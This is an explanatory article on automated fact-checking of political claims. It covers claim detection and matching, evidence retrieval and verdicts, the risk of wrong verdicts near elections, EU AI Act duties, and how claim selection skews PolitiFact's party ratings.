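# Automated fact-checking of political speech in elections

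## What automated fact-checking is and why it began with politicians

Automated fact-checking is the use of software to find factual claims in speech or writing, look for evidence about them and judge whether they are true. It imitates, in whole or in part, a kind of journalism closely tied to election campaigns, and many of its early tools and datasets dealt with statements by politicians. *Fact Checking* (Vlachos and Riedel, 2014), an early attempt to define the task for computers, described it as assigning a truth value to a claim made in a particular context. It considered claims by politicians, pundits and other public figures.

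### How people check a political claim

In a political fact-check, someone chooses a claim, gathers evidence about it and publishes a verdict, a rating such as true, half true or false. A fact-checker is a person or organisation that does this professionally.

PolitiFact, an American fact-checking website, has published its procedure. Every day, its staff look through speeches, ads, press releases and interview transcripts. They cannot check everything, so they select the most newsworthy statements. According to *Principles of PolitiFact* (Adair, 2013), they ask whether a statement rests on a verifiable fact, might leave a misleading impression, is significant, is likely to be repeated, and would make a typical listener wonder if it is true. A writer then researches the claim through on-the-record interviews and documents. A PolitiFact checklist adds a general web search, followed by narrower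 searches for particular phrases, file types and sites. The speaker bears the burden of proof. The writer recommends one of six ratings, from True to Pants on Fire (inaccurate and ridiculous), and a panel of at least three editors makes the final decision.

All this takes several hours or days for a single check, according to *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021). *Developing Automated Tools for Political Fact-Checking*, by O'Boyle and Feng, describes a process that takes at least a day and can take more than a week.

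### What counts as a factual claim

A candidate for governor might say in a debate: "Since my opponent took office, this state has lost 40,000 factory jobs. That is a disgrace. I will bring every one of them back. Give her four more years and the rest will go too." Only the first sentence is a factual claim, meaning a statement that evidence could show to be true or false. The second is a value judgement, the third a promise and the fourth a prediction, and no evidence available that night could settle them. PolitiFact does not rate opinions, and it tracks campaign promises on separate meters.

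Vlachos and Riedel defined the task more narrowly than journalists do. They excluded predictions and claims about causes, such as whether a particular law changed a statistic. They also excluded statements whose verdicts relied on private communications or other data missing from the internet. They kept 106 of 221 statements that professional fact-checkers had already rated, so their first definition of the task left out more than half of the sample.

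Not every factual claim is worth checking. Hassan, Li and Tremayne (2015), in *Detecting Check-worthy Factual Claims in Presidential Debates*, separate unimportant facts ("Next Tuesday is Election Day") from check-worthy claims, whose truth the public would want to know ("He voted against the first Gulf War"). Whether a claim is check-worthy depends on the audience and the date, so some researchers avoid the label and ask only whether readily available evidence could settle the claim. A newsroom with a deadline still has to rank claims, so fact-checking ends up including selection, meaning every step that decides which claims get checked, even if nobody designs those steps.

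Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Lying requires intent, and a fact-check seldom includes evidence of that. For example, employment figures can show that the candidate was wrong about factory jobs, but not whether the candidate knew the claim was false.

### One sentence through the software

Accounts of automated fact-checking divide it into different numbers of steps. *The State of Automated Factchecking* (Babakar and Moy, 2016), a report from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, lists four: monitoring, spotting claims, checking them and publishing. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) lists three, plus a fourth for systems that also produce explanations. The order is much the same everywhere, and the sentence about factory jobs can illustrate each step, starting with the first.

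First, speech-recognition software turns the candidate's voice into text. The record also needs the speaker, place and date, because a phrase like "since my opponent took office" can't be interpreted without them. O'Boyle and Feng, who worked on a matching tool at Duke University, list the usual failures. Applause and people talking over each other cause misheard words, so "40,000" might come out as "14,000". The software may also cut a sentence in half and separate the number from what it describes. If the candidate had said "it has lost 40,000 of them", a program would need the earlier sentences to work out what "it" and "them" were. Punctuation can matter too. Pablo Fernández of the Argentine fact-checker Chequeado, writing for Poynter (2017), pointed out that "1.000" is a thousand in Spanish and one in English.

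The next step is claim detection, in which software picks out the factual or check-worthy claims in the transcript. The factory sentence should rank high, partly because it contains a number. Hassan and colleagues found numbers in 45% of the check-worthy sentences in their debate data and in 6% of the non-factual ones. Much of the transcript will not be check-worthy. *Detecting Check-Worthy Claims in Political Debates, Speeches, and Interviews Using Audio Data* (2023) presents a dataset of 48 hours of American political speech, in which 748 of 34,489 sentences, about 2%, were check-worthy. The dataset counts a sentence as check-worthy only if human fact-checkers had checked it, so the figure partly reflects how little they check. Hassan and colleagues asked people to label sentences directly, and among the sentences on which two reliable raters agreed, 28% were check-worthy.

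Precision and recall measure how well a tool does this job. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are check-worthy, and recall is the share of check-worthy sentences that the tool flags. Suppose a debate has 1,000 sentences, 20 of them check-worthy, and a tool flags 30, 15 of them correctly. Its precision is 15/30, or 50%, and its recall is 15/20, or 75%. Flagging all 1,000 sentences would raise recall to 100% but cut precision to 2%.

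Improving precision usually lowers recall, and vice versa. Hassan and colleagues end their paper by reporting 85% precision and 65% recall, but their detailed results show that no single model achieved both. The model with 85% precision found only 47% of the check-worthy sentences, while the best model that found 65% had 69% precision. Babakar and Moy prefer precision. They argue that a tool that checks 10% of claims accurately saves work, whereas one that checks 20% and gets half of them wrong creates more.

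Next the software tries claim matching, which means finding an earlier fact-check that covers the new claim. If a fact-checker reviewed an ad last month saying that "40,000 manufacturing workers were laid off on her watch", the tool should match the new claim to that check, but not to one about 40,000 teaching jobs. Graves's 2018 survey of the field, *Understanding the Promise and Limits of Automated Fact-Checking*, reported that software could reliably catch close variants of a statement but had trouble with paraphrases, so catching more versions of a claim meant accepting more false matches. Even when a match is correct, the old verdict may no longer hold if new employment figures have appeared since last month.

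If nothing matches, the software has to search for evidence. Vlachos and Riedel suggested first turning the claim into questions, such as how many factory jobs the state had when the governor took office and how many it has now. To answer them from official statistics, according to Babakar and Moy, a tool needs the location of the right figures, a version of them that software can read, and the caveats, such as a change in how statisticians count. Suppose the answers are 300,000 jobs at the start of her term, 260,000 at the lowest point and 285,000 today.

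The next step is the verdict. The state did lose 40,000 factory jobs, but it has regained 25,000 of them, for a net loss of 15,000. Many research systems choose among three labels: supported, refuted, or not enough evidence. Guo and colleagues often prefer these labels to "true" and "false" because the software usually accepts its sources without checking them. "Refuted" seems right here if "has lost" means the net change. The choice is less clear on PolitiFact's scale, where Half True is for statements that leave out important details and Mostly False is for those that contain an element of truth but ignore critical facts. Either would be defensible, and a model trained on such ratings has to learn where the editors draw the line. Researchers often score models on this step with macro F1, a number from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall for each verdict and counts every verdict equally,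 so ignoring the rare verdicts does little to raise a model's score.

The last step is to write an explanation, here a sentence or two giving the three job totals and their source. Guo and colleagues warn that a plausible explanation may not be faithful, meaning it may not reflect how the model reached its verdict.

### A true number and a vague comparison

A fuller look at the same table exposes the problem with the factory claim, but that is not always enough. Mevan Babakar of Full Fact gave Graves the example of the UK murder rate, which appears to spike in 2003. The statistic is accurate, but officials recorded a notorious serial killer's murders that year. A politician who cited the spike as evidence of a violent year would pass a check against the official figures while misleading the audience. To catch this, software would need the footnote as well as the number. Guo and colleagues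 give a simpler example, "I have never lost a game of chess," which is true of anyone who has never played.

Vague comparisons cause a different difficulty. In 2013 George Osborne, then Britain's finance minister, defended his record by saying "Real household disposable income is rising," without saying since when. The fact-checkers at Channel 4, a British broadcaster, found that income had grown in the latest quarter on record but had fallen by 0.1% over the latest two. Comparing the latest four quarters with the previous four showed a fall, while comparing 2012 with 2011 showed a rise. They rated the claim half true. Vlachos and Riedel used it to show that different but reasonable readings of the same data can lead to different conclusions. Even a tool with perfect access to the statistics would have to pick a period or report that the answer depends on the period. Some human fact-checkers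 avoid such claims altogether; Check Your Fact's *Our Methodology* rules out claims with ambiguous wording.

### Why politicians came first

Political speech is public, and much of it already exists as text. Hassan and colleagues extracted 20,788 sentences of five words or more spoken by the candidates from transcripts of all 30 general-election presidential debates from 1960 to 2012. But some political speech is harder to collect. In 2016, Babakar and Moy could monitor Parliament and major British media but had no tool for reading Facebook posts, and they expected campaigns to send ever more narrowly targeted messages. The speech that was easiest to collect was already being followed by large audiences and many reporters.

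Politicians also repeat claims because campaign managers want them to stay on message, so one fact-check may be useful many times. In Facebook's interview *Automation Plus Expert Journalism* (2019), Full Fact said that its staff could not spot every repetition of a claim they knew to be false, and that automated tools let them ask for corrections within hours rather than weeks. The tools can spot repetitions only after someone has checked the claim, and they work less well when the wording changes.

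Many political claims, such as those about jobs or crime, concern subjects covered by official statistics, which software can look up. But only 45% of check-worthy debate sentences contain a number, and Graves found in 2018 that ClaimBuster, one leading tool, could send only a tiny fraction of real political statements to the structured database it used for answers. Software of that period handled "Lesotho has a population of 2 million" reasonably well but struggled with "Lesotho is the smallest country in Africa". Newer systems that search the open web depend less on structured data, but they cannot find figures that a government never published. Access to data tends to be worst in authoritarian countries, where fact-checking is most needed.

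Automated fact-checking also began with politicians because training a model takes many examples with the right answer attached, and fact-checkers had been publishing those for years. Vlachos and Riedel noted that they didn't have to label statements themselves, only judge which were suitable. Their dataset of 106 claims was followed in 2017 by Liar, which has 12,836 claims from PolitiFact. *FEVER* (2018), which introduced a much larger dataset of claims written from Wikipedia, pointed out that journalists' justifications were not in a form that machines could read. Some early models therefore judged claims without evidence, using only their wording and details such as the speaker's name, an approach that fails on any well-presented falsehood. The archives also contain only the claims that journalists selected, and a model trained to select claims can learn the journalists' habits.

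People most often justify automated fact-checking by the volume of claims to check, and the shortage of human checkers is well documented. Stencel, Ryan and Bricchi (2022), in *Fact Deserts*, found no local fact-checkers in 29 American states during that year's midterm elections. Duke Reporters' Lab's *Vast gaps in fact-checking across the U.S. allow politicians to elude scrutiny* (2023) found that state and local fact-checkers had checked only 19 of 50 governors, 16 of 100 senators and 33 of 435 representatives at least once during the campaign. Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, counted 437 active projects worldwide in June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. Of the 141 organisations surveyed for the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report* (2026), 61.7% had ten or fewer full-time employees and 38.3% had cut staff during 2025.

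The transcripts and the free verdicts explain why the work began with politicians better than volume does, because they gave researchers data to train systems on. Volume is a good reason to want automation, but human checkers cannot keep up with health rumours either, and in the same survey nearly as many organisations covered public health (86.1%) as elections and political claims (87.6%).

In other respects, politics was a difficult place to start. Politicians have an incentive to imply more than they assert, and small changes in wording can change the verdict. During the Brexit campaign, fact-checkers had to distinguish several versions of the claim that leaving the European Union would save Britain £350 million a week, because the versions were wrong to different degrees. The verdicts used to train models are also open to dispute. *Behind the Meter* (Adair, 2007), written six weeks after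 PolitiFact began publishing ratings, reported that some readers agreed with any given ruling and some did not. Academic critics have since objected to the intermediate labels, which may average a true half and a false half of one sentence. People disagree even about which claims deserve checking. The best raters recruited by Hassan and colleagues gave the wrong answer 14.9% of the time on test sentences whose labels three experts had agreed on.

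### From debate tools to large language models

The early goal was to show a verdict on screen while a politician was still speaking. Duke Reporters' Lab recalls a 2015 report that called this "the Holy Grail" and said it might stay out of reach for many years. The first tools were simpler. The Washington Post's Truth Teller, for example, matched statements against existing fact-checks. Researchers then turned to trained classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort sentences into categories. The 2015 debate models used counts of words, numbers, names and parts of speech, while later ones used neural networks, which learn from the examples what to look for. Full verification still seemed distant in 2018, when Vlachos told Graves that PolitiFact and Full Fact did much more advanced work than he would be able to automate for at least the next five or ten years.

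A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text that can answer questions, search the web and write explanations. A single LLM can now take a claim about factory jobs and return a verdict with reasons and sources, work that earlier researchers had divided among separate programs. Anyone can ask for one, and users of the social network X put political claims to its chatbot, Grok. Professional fact-checkers have adopted the technology more cautiously. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 53.3% of organisations had built AI tools into their work by the end of 2025, most often for research, and 73% expected AI to play a supporting role over the next three years. The share expecting it to take the lead had dropped from 12.9% to 5.8% in a year.

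## What such tools could do in an election campaign: the arguments

Researchers who build fact-checking software often leave open who would use it and how. Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos (2023), in *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts*, read the introductions of 100 highly cited papers and recorded whose claims each system would check, who would use the results and for what purpose. They judged 56% of the papers vague. The most common kind of vagueness, in 31%, was a promise to identify misinformation without any explanation of what would happen next. The paper that introduced Liar, the dataset of PolitiFact claims, gives the 2016 American presidential election as a motivation, but does not state who should use a model trained on the data or how they should use its output.

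Some papers stated clearer aims, including fully automatic fact-checking (22% of all papers), helping journalists write fact-checks (18%), and helping readers and viewers directly (8%). Although the field began with politicians, they and other public figures were the people to check in only 5.6% of the accounts that Schlichtkrull and colleagues extracted, compared with 24.9% for social media users. The survey covers what researchers wrote in well-known and therefore mostly older papers, and doesn't show what anyone did with the software. Still, nobody can test whether a tool would "fight misinformation" until someone spells out the steps by which it would do so.

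### Five roles and where each could fail

The most obvious role is informing voters before they vote. The tool has to reach the right verdict, publish it in time, reach someone who heard the claim, and persuade that person. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four succeed about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Reaching the audience is the step most likely to fail. Someone who heard a claim at a rally has little reason to open a fact-checking site, and publishing more verdicts doesn't change that. Laboratory experiments cannot test this step if the researchers show participants the correction. Testing it requires browsing records or platform data on who saw the claim and who later saw the check. Experiments are better suited to testing whether a correction persuades people and whether those who accept it vote differently, though a tool can inform voters without changing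 their votes.

Fact-checks might also deter politicians from repeating falsehoods. *Misinformation and Fact-Checking*, a review of social science research that Brewminate republished, suggests that the existence of fact-checkers may increase the harm to a politician's reputation from misleading the public, even where corrections fail to repair the damage. Suppose a politician gains *b* by repeating a false claim and loses *c* if someone exposes it, and the chance of exposure is *p*. Repeating the claim is a net loss when *p* × *c* is greater than *b*. Claim matching raises *p*. If *p* rises from 10% to 60%, the penalty needed to deter the politician falls from ten times the gain to about 1.7 times. But the software does not raise *c*, and could lower it if flags become so common that nobody reports them. It is also doubtful that exposure hurts politicians much, since their supporters may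 not mind. Researchers could test this by warning a random selection of politicians that fact-checkers are watching them, then comparing how often the warned and unwarned groups make false claims.

A more modest aim is to free journalists' time. Full Fact's *Automated Fact Checking* (2016), a page the charity has since updated, describes tools meant to assist its staff, not replace them. The tools should help staff identify the most important thing to check each day, notice when someone repeats a known falsehood, and check claims in near real time. One program labels sentences by the type of claim they contain, which cuts the material from hundreds of thousands of sentences to tens of thousands, still far more than a newsroom can read.

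A tool frees time only if it takes over work that staff would otherwise do and saves them more time than they spend reviewing its output. The newsroom then has to put the spare hours into more or better checks. The time saving is the doubtful part. A journalist can read a debate transcript in an hour or two, whereas one check can take a day or more, so even perfect claim detection would save little on a single debate, though it would save more across dozens of broadcasts. The larger saving would come from help with finding and explaining evidence, but Schlichtkrull and colleagues found that 81% of the papers whose goal was to replace professional fact-checkers relied on classification and only 31% included evidence retrieval. The right test is a record of hours worked and checks published, with and without the tool, because precision and recall don't measure time saved.

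The fourth role is answering individual voters' questions. Millions of people now use chatbots to find information about elections, according to the interview *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026). In it, Larry Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University's law school, said that the federal government had cut back its support for election officials, including its work to spread accurate information. A chatbot could fill some of that gap if its replies are accurate and if voters doubt a claim enough to ask about it, ask without assuming the answer, and notice when a reply is wrong.

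The weak point is that errors may go unnoticed, because no editor sees the exchange between voter and chatbot. Schlichtkrull and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people often accepted AI suggestions without checking them, even when they were wrong. They also cite a more hopeful result from Fan and colleagues, whose system wrote short evidence briefs that helped crowdworkers judge claims more accurately. Audits can measure how often chatbots make mistakes about an election, but researchers need experiments that plant errors in some of the answers to find out whether voters catch them.

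Finally, a tool could direct attention to claims nobody has examined. In the 2022 campaign, fact-checkers did not check most American governors and members of Congress. To help, software needs transcripts of what neglected politicians say, a way to rank their claims by importance, and a journalist with time to check the top ones. The ranking is the most likely to go wrong, because a model trained on past fact-checks may send journalists back to the politicians and topics they already cover. An audit could compare the claims the tool selected with a random sample of everything the politicians said, labelled by people who don't know which ones it selected.

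### A wrong verdict two days before the vote

Between elections, a fact-checker can usually correct a mistake before anyone has acted on it, but a correction published after election day cannot help anyone decide how to vote. A campaign also brings a surge of speeches, ads and interviews. Suppose a tool judges 200 claims in an ordinary week and 2,000 in the last week of a campaign, and is right 95% of the time in both. Its wrong verdicts rise from 10 to 100, while the number of editors who might catch them stays the same. Those editors are also in a hurry, and Schlichtkrull and colleagues point to research on journalists who rely too heavily on search engines under tight deadlines and get a distorted picture as a result.

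In the earlier example of the governor, the state had 300,000 factory jobs when she took office and has 285,000 now. On Sunday evening, two days before the vote, her challenger correctly says, "We have 15,000 fewer factory jobs than on the day she took office." But the statistics office widened its definition of a factory job halfway through her term, and the tool takes the starting figure from an old table, which gives 280,000 under the narrower definition. The tool compares that with today's 285,000, finds a gain of 5,000 and publishes the verdict "false" at 8 p.m.

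By 10 p.m. the governor's campaign has put the verdict in an online ad. Real campaigns use fact-checks this way too, and the American Press Institute found many examples of political operations misusing them. It urged newsrooms to police such references aggressively. In this case the campaign quotes the verdict accurately, so there is no misuse to expose. The challenger's staff complain overnight, and the statistics office opens on Monday at nine. An editor publishes a correction at 2 p.m., 18 hours after the wrong verdict appeared and 17 hours before the polls open.

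Suppose 200,000 people who have yet to vote saw the verdict, and the correction reaches 30% of them. The other 140,000 vote with the wrong information. If 1% of those, or 1,400 people, switch from the challenger to the governor, the margin moves by 2,800, because each switch takes a vote from one side and adds one to the other. All these numbers are invented, and 1% may be far too high. A shift of that size would decide only a very close race. Still, if the mistake had happened six weeks earlier, there would have been time to repeat the correction, and the challenger could have raised it in a debate.

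Leaving claims unchecked can also misinform voters, as it would have if the challenger's claim had been false. A newsroom that switches off its tool for the last week also gives campaigns a reason to save their worst claims for that week. It would be better for the newsroom to keep using the software to flag and match claims for staff, and to publish only the verdicts that a person has traced back to the original figures. In the factory case, that person would have needed to read a footnote about the change in definition.

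### Whether political claims can be settled as facts

In the factory case, the tool missed what was assumed to be the right answer. Some critics doubt that political claims usually have a right answer. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) objected that fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as a single fact, and rate predictions before the outcome is known. They argued that these habits come from a "naïve political epistemology", the assumption that facts are unambiguous and so leave nothing for honest people to dispute. A fact-checker who assumes this will see a politician who interprets the evidence differently as lying to some degree.

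Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that Uscinski and Butler had taken some examples from organisations that did not check facts regularly or consistently, generalised too far from those examples, and given no numbers for some of their criticisms. Amazeen's own study found a high level of consistency in fact-checking. Amazeen argued that fact-checking has an important role as long as politicians engage in unambiguous deception.

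Uscinski (2015) replied to Amazeen in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)* that agreement between fact-checkers does not establish accuracy, since shared political bias would also produce agreement. Uscinski also argued that Amazeen had ignored the difference between verifiable facts and claims about the future or about causes, which remain open to dispute. An opinion piece from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank in Washington, argues similarly that on questions where economists and scientists disagree, citing one side as if it established the fact "is advocacy, not verification".

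Uscinski is right about agreement, and the point applies even more strongly to software. Several models trained on the same archive of verdicts may give the same verdicts because they have learned the same editors' habits. Consistency is therefore poor evidence that an automated verdict is correct, and testing one requires a standard outside the archive, such as official figures.

But the objection doesn't apply to every political claim. "The state has 15,000 fewer factory jobs than when she took office" can be checked against records once everyone agrees on what counts as a factory job, whereas economists could argue for years about whether her taxes drove those jobs away. Vlachos and Riedel excluded predictions and causal claims from their task, and Full Fact's program labels claims by type, so a newsroom could withhold automated verdicts on the types that stay contestable. The tool would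 then cover fewer claims, and would leave out claims about who caused what, which are often the ones that matter most in a campaign.

A tool could also present evidence without a verdict. That would avoid some disputes over ratings, but Schlichtkrull and colleagues warn that evidence can mislead too. Users may accept a system's choice of the most relevant source when they would otherwise have chosen another. A long list of documents may also sway them, even if the documents all come from the same original source.

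### Who controls the verdicts

Even a tool restricted to verifiable claims gives its operator some influence over an election. The operator chooses which speeches to monitor, which sources to trust, how much confidence to require before publishing, and how to word the result. A biased operator could tilt any of these choices without issuing a false verdict. Newspapers and broadcasters have always had similar powers, but if many newsrooms and platforms rely on one tool, a mistake or bias in it reaches all their audiences at once. Researchers have paid little attention to the operator's influence. Schlichtkrull and colleagues found a discussion of who would own the model in only 10.2% of clear accounts of a system's use and 2.8% of vague ones.

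One reply is that the operator could publish the tool's sources and instructions, along with a log of every claim it flagged, including those that staff decided not to check. Outsiders could then compare how it treated each party. This is a good safeguard against lasting bias, but an audit takes weeks and the vote may be over by then. Campaigns could also study the instructions and word their claims to get around them. And publishing the instructions given to an LLM does not show how it arrived at a particular verdict.

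A right of appeal deals with individual errors. In the factory case, the challenger's appeal succeeded quickly, within 18 hours, but the correction still did not reach most of the people who had seen the verdict. Appeals also favour candidates with staff to write them. A candidate for county sheriff may not even learn of the verdict before election day.

Human sign-off happens before publication, which makes it the most useful of these safeguards in the last days of a campaign. It also takes a lot of staff time. If editors spend ten minutes on each of the 2,000 verdicts in the final week, they need 333 hours, or more than eight people working full time. Many fact-checking organisations have ten or fewer employees. At 30 seconds per verdict, the work would take only 17 hours, but the editors would mostly be trusting the tool. Sign-off therefore limits how many verdicts a newsroom can responsibly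 publish, and much of the case for automation is that it lets newsrooms publish more.

### What European Union law requires

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on high-risk AI systems, including some used in elections. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) require that such an election system be intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum or the way people vote, and that people be directly exposed to its output. The intended purpose is the one the provider specifies, including in advertising. Being capable of influencing voters is not enough for a system to qualify, and whether it succeeds makes no difference.

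Neither the draft nor the examples on the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* page name fact-checking tools. The examples inside the category include chatbots that political actors use to win support for a candidate and AI applications that recommend a party to a voter. The examples outside the category include chatbots that give neutral information on behalf of election authorities and systems that monitor what elected officials do in parliament. According to the draft, media outlets fall outside "in many cases", but possibly not if they are run by a party or affiliated with a campaign.

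On this reading, a tool that only flags claims for journalists is outside the high-risk category, because voters never see its output. An independent newsroom's public verdicts are probably outside too, since their purpose is to inform. A party's automated checker of its opponents' speeches would probably be inside. General-purpose chatbots are harder to place. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked*, an analysis of the draft guidelines, concludes that a chatbot without safeguards on election questions could count as high-risk, and asks the Commission to state the rule more clearly. The objection about authority concerns a tool's effect on voters, but the legal test concerns its purpose, so an independent tool could swing a close race by mistake without counting as high-risk.

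None of the high-risk duties apply yet. An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them for stand-alone systems, including election systems, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reported. European Partnership for Democracy expects the final guidelines by the end of 2026. When the duties do apply, providers will have to manage risks, keep automatic logs and design their systems for human oversight, according to the European Broadcasting Union's guide to AI fact-checking tools, *Handbook on the legal and ethical obligations to developers and deployers* (Wistehube, Lavoir and colleagues, 2025).

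The Act's transparency duties apply to some fact-checking tools. They took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Piñeiro's *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (2026). Chatbot providers must ensure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The law firm VdA gives 2 December 2026 as the start date for a separate duty to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Organisations that publish AI-written text on matters of public interest must label it, but Wistehube and colleagues point out an exemption for text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. A newsroom therefore has to label the software's verdicts only if it publishes them without human sign-off.

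Article 35 of the Digital Services Act separately requires very large platforms and search engines to mitigate systemic risks to elections while protecting freedom of expression. This duty covers a fact-checking chatbot built into a very large platform, but not an independent fact-checker's website. The Commission issued guidelines on elections in 2024. On 10 November 2026 it opened a consultation on a revised draft, which covers generative AI in particular (*Commission invites views on draft revised election guidelines under Digital Services Act*). Comments closed on 23 November, and the Commission has not yet adopted the new version.

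## How the choice of claims shapes a politician's record

PolitiFact publishes tables that tally each politician's ratings. In 2009 Bill Adair, then its editor, compared them to "the back of a baseball card" and said they showed a politician's "batting average". Smart Politics (2011), a blog by the political scientist Eric Ostermeier, quoted the remark in an audit of the site's ratings. Unlike a batting average, which counts every official time at bat, the tables count only the claims PolitiFact's staff chose to check, so they can mislead readers even if every rating is correct.

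### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose a share *p* of a party's factual claims is false. Fact-checkers check a share *f* of the false claims and a share *t* of the true ones, and their verdicts are always right. The share of published verdicts that are "false" is then

*pf* / (*pf* + (1 − *p*)*t*)

The published share of false claims is the number of false claims that fact-checkers check divided by the total number of claims they check. If they check the same proportion of false claims as of true ones, the published share matches the share among all the politician's claims.

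Suppose two parties each make 1,000 claims, 20% of them false. Fact-checkers check 10% of each party's true claims, but 30% of Party A's false claims and only 15% of Party B's.

| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims made | 200 | 200 |
| True claims made | 800 | 800 |
| "False" verdicts published | 60 | 30 |
| "True" verdicts published | 80 | 80 |
| Published share false | 60/140 = 43% | 30/110 = 27% |

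The parties are equally honest, but Party A looks much less honest. Both also look less honest than they are, because the fact-checkers were more likely to select their false claims than their true ones.

The formula is easier to use with odds, here the number of false claims for every true one. The published odds equal the real odds multiplied by *f*/*t*. Both parties' real odds are 200/800, or 0.25. Since *f*/*t* is 3 for Party A and 1.5 for Party B, their published odds are 0.75 and 0.375. Only the ratio matters, so checking twice as many claims of both kinds would make the record longer but no more accurate. Selection can also hide a real difference. If a third of Party B's claims were false and fact-checkers chose claims the same way as before, the published share of false claims would be 43% for both parties.

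A newsroom can reasonably make *f* larger than *t*, since correcting a false claim usually helps readers more than confirming a true one. Adair said in 2009 that PolitiFact's staff checked things they were curious about and claims they thought were wrong. Choosing claims that seem wrong makes every politician look less truthful, but it changes the ratio between two parties' odds only if the staff are better at spotting one party's false claims or more eager to pursue them.

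### When software does the choosing

Software can score every sentence from every candidate by the same rule, which no editor has time to do. But small differences in scores can greatly change which claims a newsroom checks.

Suppose a tool sends a newsroom the 20 highest-scoring claims each day. One day the candidates make 30 claims about jobs, all scoring 0.80, and 30 about disability benefits, all scoring 0.78. All 20 claims the tool sends would be about jobs. If it instead picked 20 claims at random, with each claim's chance proportional to its score, about ten would be about disability benefits. Real scores vary within a topic, so a topic would seldom be excluded completely. But a party that campaigned mainly on disability benefits could still go largely unchecked, even if the tool ignored party labels.

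A model trained on journalists' past choices can also widen existing gaps in coverage. Suppose candidates make 50 important claims about jobs and 50 about water quality in one year, and journalists check 20 of the job claims and five of the water claims. A model trained on those choices estimates a 40% chance that a job claim is worth checking and a 10% chance for a water claim. The next year, candidates make the same mix of claims, and the newsroom again has time for 25 checks. It follows the model's ranking, so all 25 checks go to job claims. Over the two years, the newsroom has checked 45 of 100 job claims and five of 100 water claims. When developers retrain the model on both years, the ratio between its two estimates rises from 4:1 to 9:1.

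The training data label 95 water claims as not worth checking, whether journalists rejected them or never saw them, even though nobody decided that water had become less important. A newsroom can weaken this feedback loop by reserving some checks for claims from outside the ranking and adding the results to the training data.

### Party differences in PolitiFact's ratings

Ostermeier's audit covered 511 statements that PolitiFact rated from January 2010 to January 2011. Current and former Republican officeholders made 191 of them, and their Democratic counterparts made 179. The totals were similar, but PolitiFact rated 39% of the Republican statements False or Pants on Fire, compared with 12% of the Democratic ones. Ostermeier assumed that the ratings were fair and asked how PolitiFact had picked the statements.

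The odds formula gives the difference in selection needed to explain the gap. Republicans had 74 statements in the two lowest categories and 117 above them, while Democrats had 22 and 157. These ratings are consistent with the parties being equally honest if *f*/*t* was about 4.5 times as high for Republicans as for Democrats. They are also consistent with Republicans' real odds of making a false claim being twice as high if *f*/*t* was about 2.3 times as high, or 4.5 times as high if *f*/*t* was the same for both parties.

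Columbia Journalism Review describes how two political scientists drew opposite conclusions from the same pattern. In 2009 John Sides counted a few dozen PolitiFact ratings of claims about health care reform and found that Republicans received the two worst ratings almost three times as often as Democrats. Sides acknowledged that selection might play a part, but concluded that opponents of the reform had been more dishonest. Ostermeier found about the same ratio and suspected that it came from PolitiFact's choice of claims. A study by George Mason University's Center for Media and Public Affairs, reported in Poynter's *Study: PolitiFact finds Republicans 'less trustworthy than Democrats'*, found a similar ratio. In 100 fact-checks from President Obama's second term, PolitiFact gave its two lowest ratings to 32% of Republican claims and 11% of Democratic claims. Counting more ratings cannot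 settle the dispute, because PolitiFact selects each new batch of claims in the same way.

One result in Ostermeier's audit counts against the idea that PolitiFact was hostile to conservatives in general. Among 85 statements by ideological groups and commentators who had not held office, PolitiFact put 29% of the conservative statements and 31% of the liberal ones in the two lowest categories. General hostility should have produced a clear gap here too. However, the sample is small, and conservatives did somewhat worse when Ostermeier included the third-lowest category.

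Andreottola and Louis-Sidois (2025), in *Why Us and not Them?*, used a larger sample of PolitiFact articles, from January 2009 to January 2013. They used an OpenAI model to identify each speaker's party and counted about 2,200 statements by Republicans and 1,200 by Democrats. PolitiFact rated 69% of the Republican statements and 56% of the Democratic ones half true or worse. Some of the difference in the number of statements may be due to the 2012 Republican presidential primaries, since the Democrats had no comparable contest in these years.

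Andreottola and Louis-Sidois then asked what motives could produce such a record. In their model, two politicians compete for votes, and one of them may lack a true fact to support her case. She can admit this or make one up. A fact-checker picks one of the two politicians and reveals whether her fact is true, and a politician who is caught suffers extra damage to her reputation. A neutral fact-checker, who only wants to catch falsehoods, will concentrate on the politician more likely to make things up. The scrutiny makes her more careful, until both politicians are equally likely to state a false fact. A neutral fact-checker should therefore find the same share of false claims on both sides, but PolitiFact found different shares.

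A bias toward either party could explain the pattern. The fact-checker may strongly favour Democrats, and want to confirm their true claims while exposing Republicans' false ones. Or he may mildly favour Republicans, and get more satisfaction from catching a Democrat in a false claim. Democrats then have more reason to be careful, so they end up with fewer false claims.

This does not prove that PolitiFact was biased. The model assumes that politicians become more careful when they expect scrutiny, and that a neutral fact-checker cares only about catching falsehoods. PolitiFact also wants claims that are newsworthy and likely to spread, so it could treat both parties alike and still find different shares. The model also excludes the possibility that fact-checkers pick more dubious claims from one side than from the other, which made Party A look worse in the earlier example. The model does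 show that critics cannot infer a bias towards Democrats from the ratings alone.

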